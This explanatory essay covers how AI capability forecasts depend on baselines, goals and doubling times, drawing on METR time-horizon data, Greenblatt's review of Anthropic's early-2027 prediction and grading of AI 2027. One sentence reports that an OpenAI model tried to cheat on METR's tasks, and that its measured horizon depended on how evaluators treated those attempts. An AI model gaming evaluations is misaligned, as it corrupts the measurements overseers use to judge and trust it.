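# How Sensitive Capability-Growth Forecasts Are to Their Starting Values and Goals

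## The parts of a growth forecast

A capability-growth forecast estimates when a technology will reach a stated level of performance, or how fast it must improve to reach that level by a stated date. People make such forecasts about solar power, quantum computers and, at present, especially artificial intelligence. AI systems can now complete programming tasks that take a skilled person hours and, by the newest measurements, days. A typical forecast estimates when they will complete programming tasks that take a person a month or a year.

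A forecaster has to settle four things. The first is the *starting value*, often called the *baseline*, which is the level of capability from which the forecast begins. Here it is the length of task that the best AI systems can handle today, which this example assumes is 40 hours, or one working week. The second is the *goal level*, or target, which is the level the forecaster wants to predict a date for. Full-time work comes to about 2,000 hours a year, so a month-long task takes about 167 hours and a year-long task about 2,000.

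The next part is the *growth rate*, which AI forecasters mostly state as a *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. Differences that look small add up quickly. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. The measured rate can also vary with the *reference period*, the span of past years used to measure it.

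The last part is the *shape of the curve*, an assumption about whether and how the growth rate will change between now and the goal. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth might also slow as it nears a ceiling.

### Two questions

Given a rate, a forecaster can work out when the goal arrives. If the doubling time *D* stays constant, the time *T* needed to get from a starting value *S* to a goal *G* is

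$$T = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{G}{S}\right)$$

where the logarithm is simply the number of doublings between *S* and *G*. From 40 hours to 2,000 hours is a factor of 50, or about 5.6 doublings (five would give 1,280 hours, six 2,560). At 3.6 months each, they take about 20 months.

Given a date, the same formula yields the rate that the goal requires:

$$D = \frac{T}{\log_2(G/S)}$$

Suppose someone claims in late November 2026 that AI will handle year-long tasks by the end of 2027. That leaves a little over 13 months for 5.6 doublings, so the doubling time would have to average about 2.4 months.

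The two calculations need different evidence. To estimate when the goal will be reached, a forecaster must choose and defend a growth rate. A forecaster can calculate the growth rate needed to meet a deadline from just the starting value, the goal and the deadline, and the question is then whether anything on record has grown that fast. Both results depend on the starting value and the goal only through their ratio, so raising the goal tenfold has the same effect as lowering the starting value tenfold.

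### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known figures for software tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, defines a *time horizon* as the length of task at which METR predicts that an AI system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured in *human completion time*, the time a skilled person takes on the task. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is, not how long the AI runs. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

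METR starts from a fixed collection of tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced the version called Time Horizon 1.1 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it. METR's March 2026 post on its statistical methods describes a suite of about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity; 66 are very short software actions and five are larger projects in machine-learning research. The shortest task is one second long, and the longest is between 20 and 30 hours.

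To put a length on a task, METR contracts professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that vary by multiples: for one hour and four hours it is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, it falls back on estimates. The contractors come to each task cold, much as a new hire would, so METR thinks its lengths probably overstate how long an expert who already knew the project would need. (METR calls these timed attempts "baselines", which has nothing to do with the starting value of a forecast.)

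Each AI model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Its staff also search the attempts for cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat.

Models pass nearly all of the shortest tasks and fail more often as tasks lengthen. For each model separately, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to this decline. The probability *p* that a model succeeds at a task of human completion time *t* is

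$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The numbers *h* and *β* belong to the model, and METR picks the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside *σ* is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* governs how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

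$$t_{80} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with *h* = 8 hours and *β* = 1 has an 80% horizon of 8 × ¼, or 2 hours. Its predicted chance of success is 89% on a one-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task. If *β* were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would drop to 8 × 1/16, or half an hour, but the 50% horizon would still be 8 hours.

Real models can have slopes close to that flatter one. On METR's standard fit, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. These values imply a *β* of roughly 0.6. Two forecasters using the same test results can therefore start about a factor of ten apart if one requires a 50% success rate and the other requires 80%.

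A model completes some tasks well beyond its horizon and fails others well short of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is easy to misread as the longest task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which republishes the measurements, describes it that way at one point before giving the correct definition further down.

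The definition also limits what can count as a month-long or year-long goal. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. An AI that solved a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not have shown a thousand-hour horizon, because it would only have done a one-hour task a thousand times.

### Reading the trend

The horizons in METR's series differ so much that a chart with a linear scale cannot show them together legibly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists horizons of 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), about 2 hours for OpenAI's later o3, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. On such a chart one metre tall, with 12 hours at the top, o3 would be 17 centimetres from the bottom and GPT-2 about a twentieth of a millimetre.

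A *logarithmic scale* solves this by giving equal distances to equal ratios. The step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from 10 hours to 20. GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 are about 14.4 doublings apart, so each doubling would take up about 7 centimetres on the same one-metre chart. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Superexponential growth bends upward, and slowing growth bends downward.

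When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a finite date. METR fits a logistic curve to each model, but it does not use one for the trend across models because it has seen no slowing. However, the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, as METR acknowledges, so a good exponential fit to past data cannot rule out a later ceiling.

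### The newest figure and its interval

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Since May, METR had warned that its existing task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to test the strongest models properly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The example above uses these two figures, with the work week taken as 40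 hours.

"About a work week" is a round number, and any horizon should come with a *confidence interval*, a range around the estimate showing how much it might have changed if the tests had turned out somewhat differently. METR builds its intervals by resampling, which means drawing a new collection at random from its own task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and fitting the curve again. It does this many times, and a 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

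In December 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR says that intervals on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite often extended a factor of two in both directions. At that proportion, the interval for a 40-hour horizon would be roughly 20 to 80 hours, though the longer tasks in the November suite may have narrowed that range.

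### Why the answers differ by years

Forecasts based on METR's series have given widely separated dates. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* extrapolates the trend to month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. A change in the growth rate alone can produce a gap of this order. METR's first study, which covered models released from 2019 to early 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months. Starting from a 40-hour time horizon in November 2026, that rate leads to year-long tasks in about March 2030, while the newer doubling time of 3.6 months leads to them in about July 2028.

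The starting value is also in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares such forecasts with records of how AI performs on real research work inside AI companies. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a fast scenario in which AI would handle tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. From the company records, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

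OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a less stark picture because it reports success rates at fixed task lengths. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Even so, the task length at which the success rate is 50% would be perhaps two hours, a small fraction of a work week.

Naam calculates that estimates extending METR's series using a general index of AI capability are 33 times OpenAI's real-world figure. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so starting from OpenAI's figure delays any fixed goal by 18 months at the newer doubling rate and by nearly three years at the older one. Naam also argues that growth on real tasks is slower than METR's trend, which would delay the goal further.

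Part of the gap, however, comes from a difference in whose work is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist might finish the same work up to ten times faster. A forecaster who replaces METR's starting value with one from company records must therefore also restate the goal in specialists' hours. Otherwise, the forecast will include this difference as growth that AI has yet to achieve.

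## How much growth a goal requires

Under steady exponential growth, a mismatch of units like the one between new hires' hours and specialists' hours changes the number of doublings required by a fixed amount. If *N* is the total number of doublings required, log₂(*G*/*S*), the earlier formulas give an arrival time of *N* × *D* and a required doubling time equal to the time available divided by *N*.

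Halving the starting value or doubling the goal adds exactly one to *N*, which delays reaching the goal by one doubling time, however far away it is. A tenfold change in either is about 3.3 doublings, or 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 23 months if it is seven.

Demanding higher reliability also increases the number of doublings a goal requires. On METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon lies 2/*β* doublings below the 50% horizon. The *β* implied for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.6, so the gap is again 3.3 doublings. If the goal stays at one month but AI must succeed 80% of the time, the forecast date moves back by roughly a year at the faster rate, provided *β* stays the same.

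An error that multiplies the starting value and the goal by the same factor has no effect, because the factor cancels in *G*/*S*. If the contractors who time tasks for METR take three times as long as experienced employees would, whatever the length of the task, a forecaster who states both values in contractors' hours still gets the right date. But if the goal is a task that takes an experienced employee 167 hours, a contractor would need about 500, and a forecaster who enters 167 alongside a starting value in contractors' hours leaves out 1.6 doublings. The cancellation also fails if the error grows with the length of the task. If contractors take twice as long as experienced employees on one-day tasks and four times as long on year-long ones, going from one-day to year-long tasks takes one more doubling in contractors' hours than in employees' hours.

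### A near goal and a distant one

METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is a good test case because it is so uncertain. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, the limit of its older suite, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table below shows how fast the horizon would have to double to reach month-long tasks within 12 months of the model's release, or year-long tasks within 24, if the true starting value were 8.5, 16 or 55 hours.

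| Starting value | Doublings to 167 hours | Required doubling time, 12 months | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Required doubling time, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 2.8 months | 7.9 | 3.0 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 3.5 months | 7.0 | 3.4 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 7.5 months | 5.2 | 4.6 months |

Starting from 16 hours, the two goals require almost the same growth rate, close to the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November. The confidence interval around that starting value affects the two goals very differently. For the month-long goal, the lowest starting value requires faster growth than the recent rate, while the highest requires slightly slower growth than METR's original seven-month doubling time. The same interval could therefore support calling this goal easy or calling it a stretch. For the year-long goal, every starting value in the table requires growth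 well above the seven-month pace, so a forecaster can say with some confidence that the older trend would miss it.

The reason is that the interval always spans the same number of doublings, about 2.7, since 55 is 6.5 times 8.5. Those 2.7 doublings are large beside the 3.4 needed for the near goal and modest beside the 7.0 needed for the distant one. For small errors, differentiating the formula for the required doubling time gives

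$$\frac{\Delta D}{D} \approx \frac{1}{\ln(G/S)} \times \frac{\Delta S}{S}$$

A starting value that is 10% too high makes the required doubling time about 4% too long for the 167-hour goal and about 2% too long for the 2,000-hour goal. As the starting value approaches the goal, the logarithm of their ratio shrinks towards zero, and the required rate becomes extremely sensitive to the starting value.

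Moving the starting value from one end of its interval to the other, however, shifts the arrival date by the same 9.7 months for both goals if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. An error in the growth rate has a larger effect on more distant goals. If a forecast starts from 16 hours and assumes a doubling time of 3.5 months, but the actual doubling time is seven, month-long tasks arrive about 12 months late and year-long tasks about 24. A forecaster should therefore worry more about the growth rate when the date is distant, but it makes sense to check the starting value first when the deadline is near.

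### What a delay costs

When growth falls short and the deadline stays fixed, the remaining doublings must happen faster. If the horizon had stayed at 16 hours for the first six months, all 3.4 doublings to month-long tasks would have had to fit into the other six, and the required doubling time would have dropped from 3.5 months to 1.8. If the horizon had instead doubled every seven months during that first half, the second half would still have needed a doubling time of about 2.4 months.

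Climate policy provides a well-documented example, although there the quantity has to shrink. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the emissions that countries have pledged with the level that would keep warming under a given limit. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2019*, greenhouse-gas emissions had risen by 1.5% a year over the previous decade, to a record 55.3 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2018. Dialogue Earth reported that holding warming to 2°C would take cuts of 2.7% a year from 2020 to 2030. Cuts of 0.7% a year would have been enough if serious action had begun in 2010.

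The required annual cut nearly quadrupled in ten years, from 0.7% to 2.7%, because less time was left and because emissions had risen. Cutting 0.7% a year from 2010 to 2030 would leave emissions about 13% below their 2010 level. If emissions had stayed flat until 2020, the same 13% cut would have had to happen in ten years, at about 1.4% a year. The rest of the increase, from 1.4% to 2.7%, comes from the higher starting value. UNEP's two rates are consistent with emissions about 14% higher in 2020 than in 2010, roughly what growth of 1.5% a year would produce. UNEP DTU Partnership, which coordinated the report, observed in *Annual 7% decrease in emissions needed for next decade* (2019) that emissions had ended up almost exactly where the first reports projected they would be in 2020 with no change of policy.

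For the stricter limit of 1.5°C, emissions had to fall by 7.6% a year from 2020, or about 55% over the decade. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, conceded that such cuts might seem impossible, at least for the following year. A required rate can make a goal look implausible without showing that anyone has abandoned it. The useful next step is to compare that rate with rates that somebody has achieved.

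### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Ryan Greenblatt made that comparison for AI in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic described powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

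Greenblatt first made this description specific enough to test. In his interpretation, powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research and development, advancing the field without human help at least as fast as human researchers do. It could do the same for research that people do remotely in most other scientific fields, one company at a time. It could also do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027. Since Anthropic's wording varied between "we expect" and "could", he assumed it meant a probability of about 50%.

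Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt built a schedule for it. He started from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fast scenario, in which AI reaches a comparable level in September 2027, six months after Anthropic's date. He also judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June, four months behind. The scenario allowed 27 months from that point, and these two gaps cut that to 17, so the same progress had to happen in roughly 60% of the time.

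The schedule gives the length of task that AI can complete more often than not, for engineering tasks picked at random inside an AI company. Greenblatt guessed that AI's horizon on such tasks was half its horizon on METR's suite, so his milestones can be converted to METR's scale. The table counts his "many months" as at least three.

| Date | Task length inside the company | Equivalent on METR's suite | Speed-up of research engineers |
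|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | one day | 16 hours | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | two weeks | 160 hours | almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | many months | 1,000 hours or more | about 5 times |

Full automation of research engineering follows in December 2026, full automation of AI research in February 2027, and powerful AI in March.

These milestones imply a doubling time of about two months from October to March. The horizon then has to grow tenfold from March to June, which means doubling every 27 days. The average doubling time over the whole period to September is at most 1.3 months. Greenblatt's trend, drawn from METR's data, would put the horizon at 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, and three hours at 80%. That is a doubling time of about six months, starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. The schedule therefore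 required growth more than four times as fast as the trend. Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

He considered several ways progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers effectively ten times faster might raise the pace of AI progress by only about 70%. If horizons grew in step, a six-month doubling time would fall to about three and a half months, still much longer than 1.3 months. A breakthrough might be enough, but he thought breakthroughs that large came closer to once a decade than every couple of years. He was more sympathetic to doubts about the trend itself. AI had barely been able to work independently on software 18 months earlier, and companies had not yet tried hard to improve performance on long tasks. That made him less sure of his numbers, though he also saw reasons the trend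 might be too optimistic. He thought that even an AI that could do all of a company's engineering might be one to four years short of powerful AI.

A year later, progress has fallen between his expectation and the schedule. He expected December 2026 to resemble the schedule's March 2026, with AI completing day-long tasks inside AI companies. At his conversion rate, Mythos Preview's 16 hours on METR's suite correspond to an eight-hour day, so AI reached that level in the spring, on schedule and about nine months ahead of his forecast. June's milestone would have corresponded to 160 hours on METR's suite, ten times the most that METR could then measure reliably, so the suite could not reliably test the two views where they began to diverge sharply.

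The work-week horizon reported in November again allows a rough comparison with the schedule. Forty hours on METR's suite converts to about 20 hours inside a company, which the schedule passes in April 2026. AI was therefore about seven months behind, having taken 13 months to make the progress that the schedule expected in about six. Growing from 40 hours to September's milestone of 1,000 takes 4.6 doublings, which would last until about April 2028 at 3.6 months each. OpenAI's own records suggest that AI was even further behind, with a success rate of 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours. Those tasks are a different mix from Greenblatt's randomly chosen engineering work, but no plausible adjustment for that difference would turn a few hours into many months. On his terms, Anthropic's prediction remains open until July 2027.

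Greenblatt also revised his views in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He wrote that METR's 50% horizon had doubled roughly every 3.5 months during 2025 and that successive models had kept beating his expectations. He nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He had been most clearly wrong about large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's horizon on these projects to be about four times its horizon on METR's suite, and now put the ratio at around 20. He still thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, so the conversion used in the comparison above has roughly held. At a factor of three, the November figure would be 13 hours.

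Revenue has also grown faster than he forecast. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by early May 2027. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, triple the figure a year before. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to more than $27 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Together, the two companies were earning more than $67 billion a year with more than eight months left before the forecast date.

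### Grading reality against *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has tested its own scenario by asking how fast reality is moving through it. For each number in *AI 2027* that they can check, the graders estimate a pace: 100% means that the quantity is growing on schedule, and 50% that it is taking twice as long. Dividing the scenario's remaining time by the pace gives a new date:

$$\text{new date} = 2025.25 + \frac{\text{scenario date} - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

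Here 2025.25 is April 2025, when the scenario came out. The method preserves the scenario's shape of progress, including the acceleration near the end, and stretches all of it evenly. It needs no doubling time, but it keeps every assumption in the scenario about the order and spacing of events.

In the scenario, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The formula shifts those two dates as follows.

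| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. The graders expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the period from automated coding to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its pace estimate to between 70% and 90%. It calculated that a pace of 75% would bring the *Automated Coder* in mid-2027. The term refers to AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo,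 one of the forecasters, noted that a pace of 60% would mean early 2028.

The forecast dates depend on where the scenario places the milestone. The calculation that gives August places the Automated Coder at the start of 2027. *AI 2027* places a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, in March 2027, which becomes late October at 75% of the scenario's pace. The two-month gap between the milestones in the scenario becomes almost three months in the forecast because it is divided by 0.75.

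A single percentage also hides a lot of variation. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real programming problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The graders got their 65% by averaging whole categories of prediction. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the graders did not want that subject to dominate. Using the median would have moved the forecast for automated coding from December 2027 to about May 2027.

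Some of the improvement between February and August probably comes from changes in what the graders counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and some older predictions about computing power. Individual measures can also jump. In February the graders had OpenAI's valuation growing at 44% of the scenario's pace. A few months later it was about on trend, according to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders. A private company's valuation changes in steps when it raises money, so its measured pace depends heavily on the date chosen.

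The graders compared the same observations of METR's 80% time horizon with two forecast curves. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the project's 2025 model, one that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66% of the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. The formula gives dates about a year apart for these two figures, even though the AI systems are the same.

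The sharpest dispute over a starting value concerns *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up work. *AI 2027* assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research noticeably. METR then ran a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the scenario's forecasters lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought uplift was about where they had originally placed it at the start of the year. The graders at the AI Futures Project explained that uplift had grown significantly during the year. But it had barely increased relative to the scenario's original numbers, which lowered the overall pace of progress measured against the scenario.

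The August update applies the formula for arrival time most directly to uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives an arrival date of May 2028. That is close to his previous median of mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where he had brought it forward from late 2029.

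The arrival date here depends far more on the present uplift than on the goal. Setting the goal at 32, the uplift at the Automated Coder in the median case of the project's full model, delays arrival by only three and a half months. Anthropic's staff put their own coding uplift at about 4 in an internal survey in April, and starting from 4 gives an arrival date of September 2027. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that METR considered biased downward because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. With that starting value, the quantity that has to grow is only 0.04, and the same five-month doubling time gives an arrival date in spring 2030.

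## How uncertain the starting value is

Time horizons are better supported by evidence than the uplift figures behind Kokotajlo's dates, but they are still uncertain. In March 2026, METR reviewed its statistical choices and recalculated the horizons of 20 models under alternative choices. It paid most attention to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was then the longest and the closest to the upper end of the task suite's range.

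Halving the starting value costs one doubling time, and the same rule extends to errors of any size. If the true value is a fraction *f* of the measured one,

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)$$

With a doubling time of four months, close to METR's recent measurements, lowering the starting value by 35% delays the forecast by about two and a half months, and halving it delays the forecast by four months. These delays would be a tenth shorter with the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November and 75% longer with METR's original doubling time of seven months.

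### Which tasks are in the suite

METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. The suite covers such a wide range of task lengths that it has only a few tasks of any given length. Tasks of the same length also differ in subject and in how messy the work is. If most of the eight-hour tasks happen to be a kind that AI does well, the estimated horizon will be too long. METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, already account for this.

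METR's time-horizon estimates changed when it revised its selection of tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models had not changed, and METR found that its new testing software accounted for little of the difference. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

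In another January note, on the limits of time horizons, a lead METR researcher admitted having no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If time horizons double every four months, going from the lower value to the higher one takes 3.6 months. Comparisons between models are somewhat safer, because a suite that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for the others.

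METR's test with private tasks also shows how uncertain the starting value is, although it looks at first like a check for cheating. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model could have seen those tasks or their solutions in training. When METR left them out, the 50% horizons of most models changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them and had succeeded 25% of the time on another, while Opus 4.6 always succeeded on both.

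Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model was also strong on other tasks of this type, which involve making a program or model as fast or accurate as possible. METR concluded that the drop probably reflects how much a few tasks can change a result. The private-only figure is therefore better treated as the result of another possible selection of tasks than as a correction.

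### The curve through the results

For the strongest models, METR's fitted curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks in the suite, where few tasks constrain it, so the horizon depends heavily on the slope. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours with a slope *β* of 1 and ten hours with a *β* of 0.6.

Until March 2026, a mistake made METR's curves slightly too flat. Statisticians often use *regularization*, a penalty on extreme parameter values that discourages a model from fitting noise. For each AI model, METR's software was choosing *h* and *β* to maximise

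$$C\sum_{t} w_t\Big(S_t\log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big) - \beta^2$$

where *S* is the observed success rate on a task, *p* is the predicted one, and the weight *w* limits the influence of large families of similar tasks. The sum rewards a good fit. The last term penalises steep slopes, and with *C* set to 10 it was strong enough to matter.

The direction of the error depended on how strong the model was. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so flattening its curve around those successes moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks, while a weak model fails at most of the suite and its crossing moves to shorter ones. METR removed the penalty's practical effect by raising *C* to 100,000, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecast based on the uncorrected figures would have been up to 1.3 months early.

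Flat curves still have a second cause, which is that models sometimes fail very short tasks. A logistic curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1 puts the chance of failing a one-minute task at about one in 720, so each such failure counts as strong evidence against that curve. A slope of 0.6 raises the predicted chance of failure to about one in 53, which fits those failures much better. But the flatter curve also predicts higher success rates on tasks longer than the model can really manage. The older suite had no tasks over 30 hours, so it held few failures that could lower that end of the curve.

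METR tested the effect by pretending that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, and the slope implied by the two horizons rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

METR then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. One capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional mistakes. Another gave all models a common slope. Others dropped the logistic curve and smoothed the observed success rates. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of curve can therefore delay a goal defined at 50% success by up to two and a half months and bring forward one defined at 80% by up to four months.

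METR tested how well each curve predicted by hiding one family of tasks at a time, refitting the curve without it and predicting the hidden results. The common slope did best. It puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the standard figure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the common slope beat METR's standard fit, on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy across 26 AI systems. On present evidence, the standard 50% figure is probably too high a starting value for a model near the end of the suite.

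Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes but rises steadily at most other lengths. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means an error of a few minutes in an early model's horizon can represent very little difference in ability, but current starting values are well above 30 minutes.

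Ududec (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, looked at where METR's predictions miss in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* and found groups of AI systems for which the prediction errors rise and fall together. Ududec then replaced METR's curve with a better one, in which an AI has to get through a series of necessary steps. That removed the pattern across AI systems, but a similar pattern across tasks remained, so some tasks are hard for AI for reasons that their length does not capture.

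### Noise in human completion times

A time horizon can't be more accurate than the task lengths used to calculate it. Where METR had several successful human attempts at a task, it used the spread between them to measure the noise. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging four attempts narrows that to a factor of about 1.6. Where METR estimated the length instead, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

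The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, where they do the most harm because those tasks largely determine the strongest model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all tasks as relying on an expert's estimate, but METR had successfully timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Random errors in task length can still bias the result in one direction. The tasks recorded as longest tend to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the highest exam scores include more than their share of lucky guesses. If a task recorded as 20 hours really takes eight, a model that completes it gets credit for a 20-hour task. Noise also weakens the measured relationship between length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. METR therefore expects noise to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models and to lower 80% horizons generally.

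METR first tried a crude correction, capping all estimated task lengths at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Gross overestimates of the longest tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the long horizons on their own.

The second correction used a technique called *SIMEX*, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR cannot take the noise out of its data, because it does not know the true lengths, but it can put more noise in and measure the effect. It multiplied the recorded lengths by random factors, with the variance of the added noise set to *λ* times the variance already present, and refitted the horizon. It did this 200 times for each value of *λ*, then fitted the relationship

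$$h(\lambda) = h(0)\,e^{k\lambda}$$

where *h*(0) is the horizon on the original data. At *λ* = 1 the data contain twice the original noise variance. At *λ* = −1 they would contain none, so the estimated noise-free horizon is *h*(0)*e*^(−*k*).

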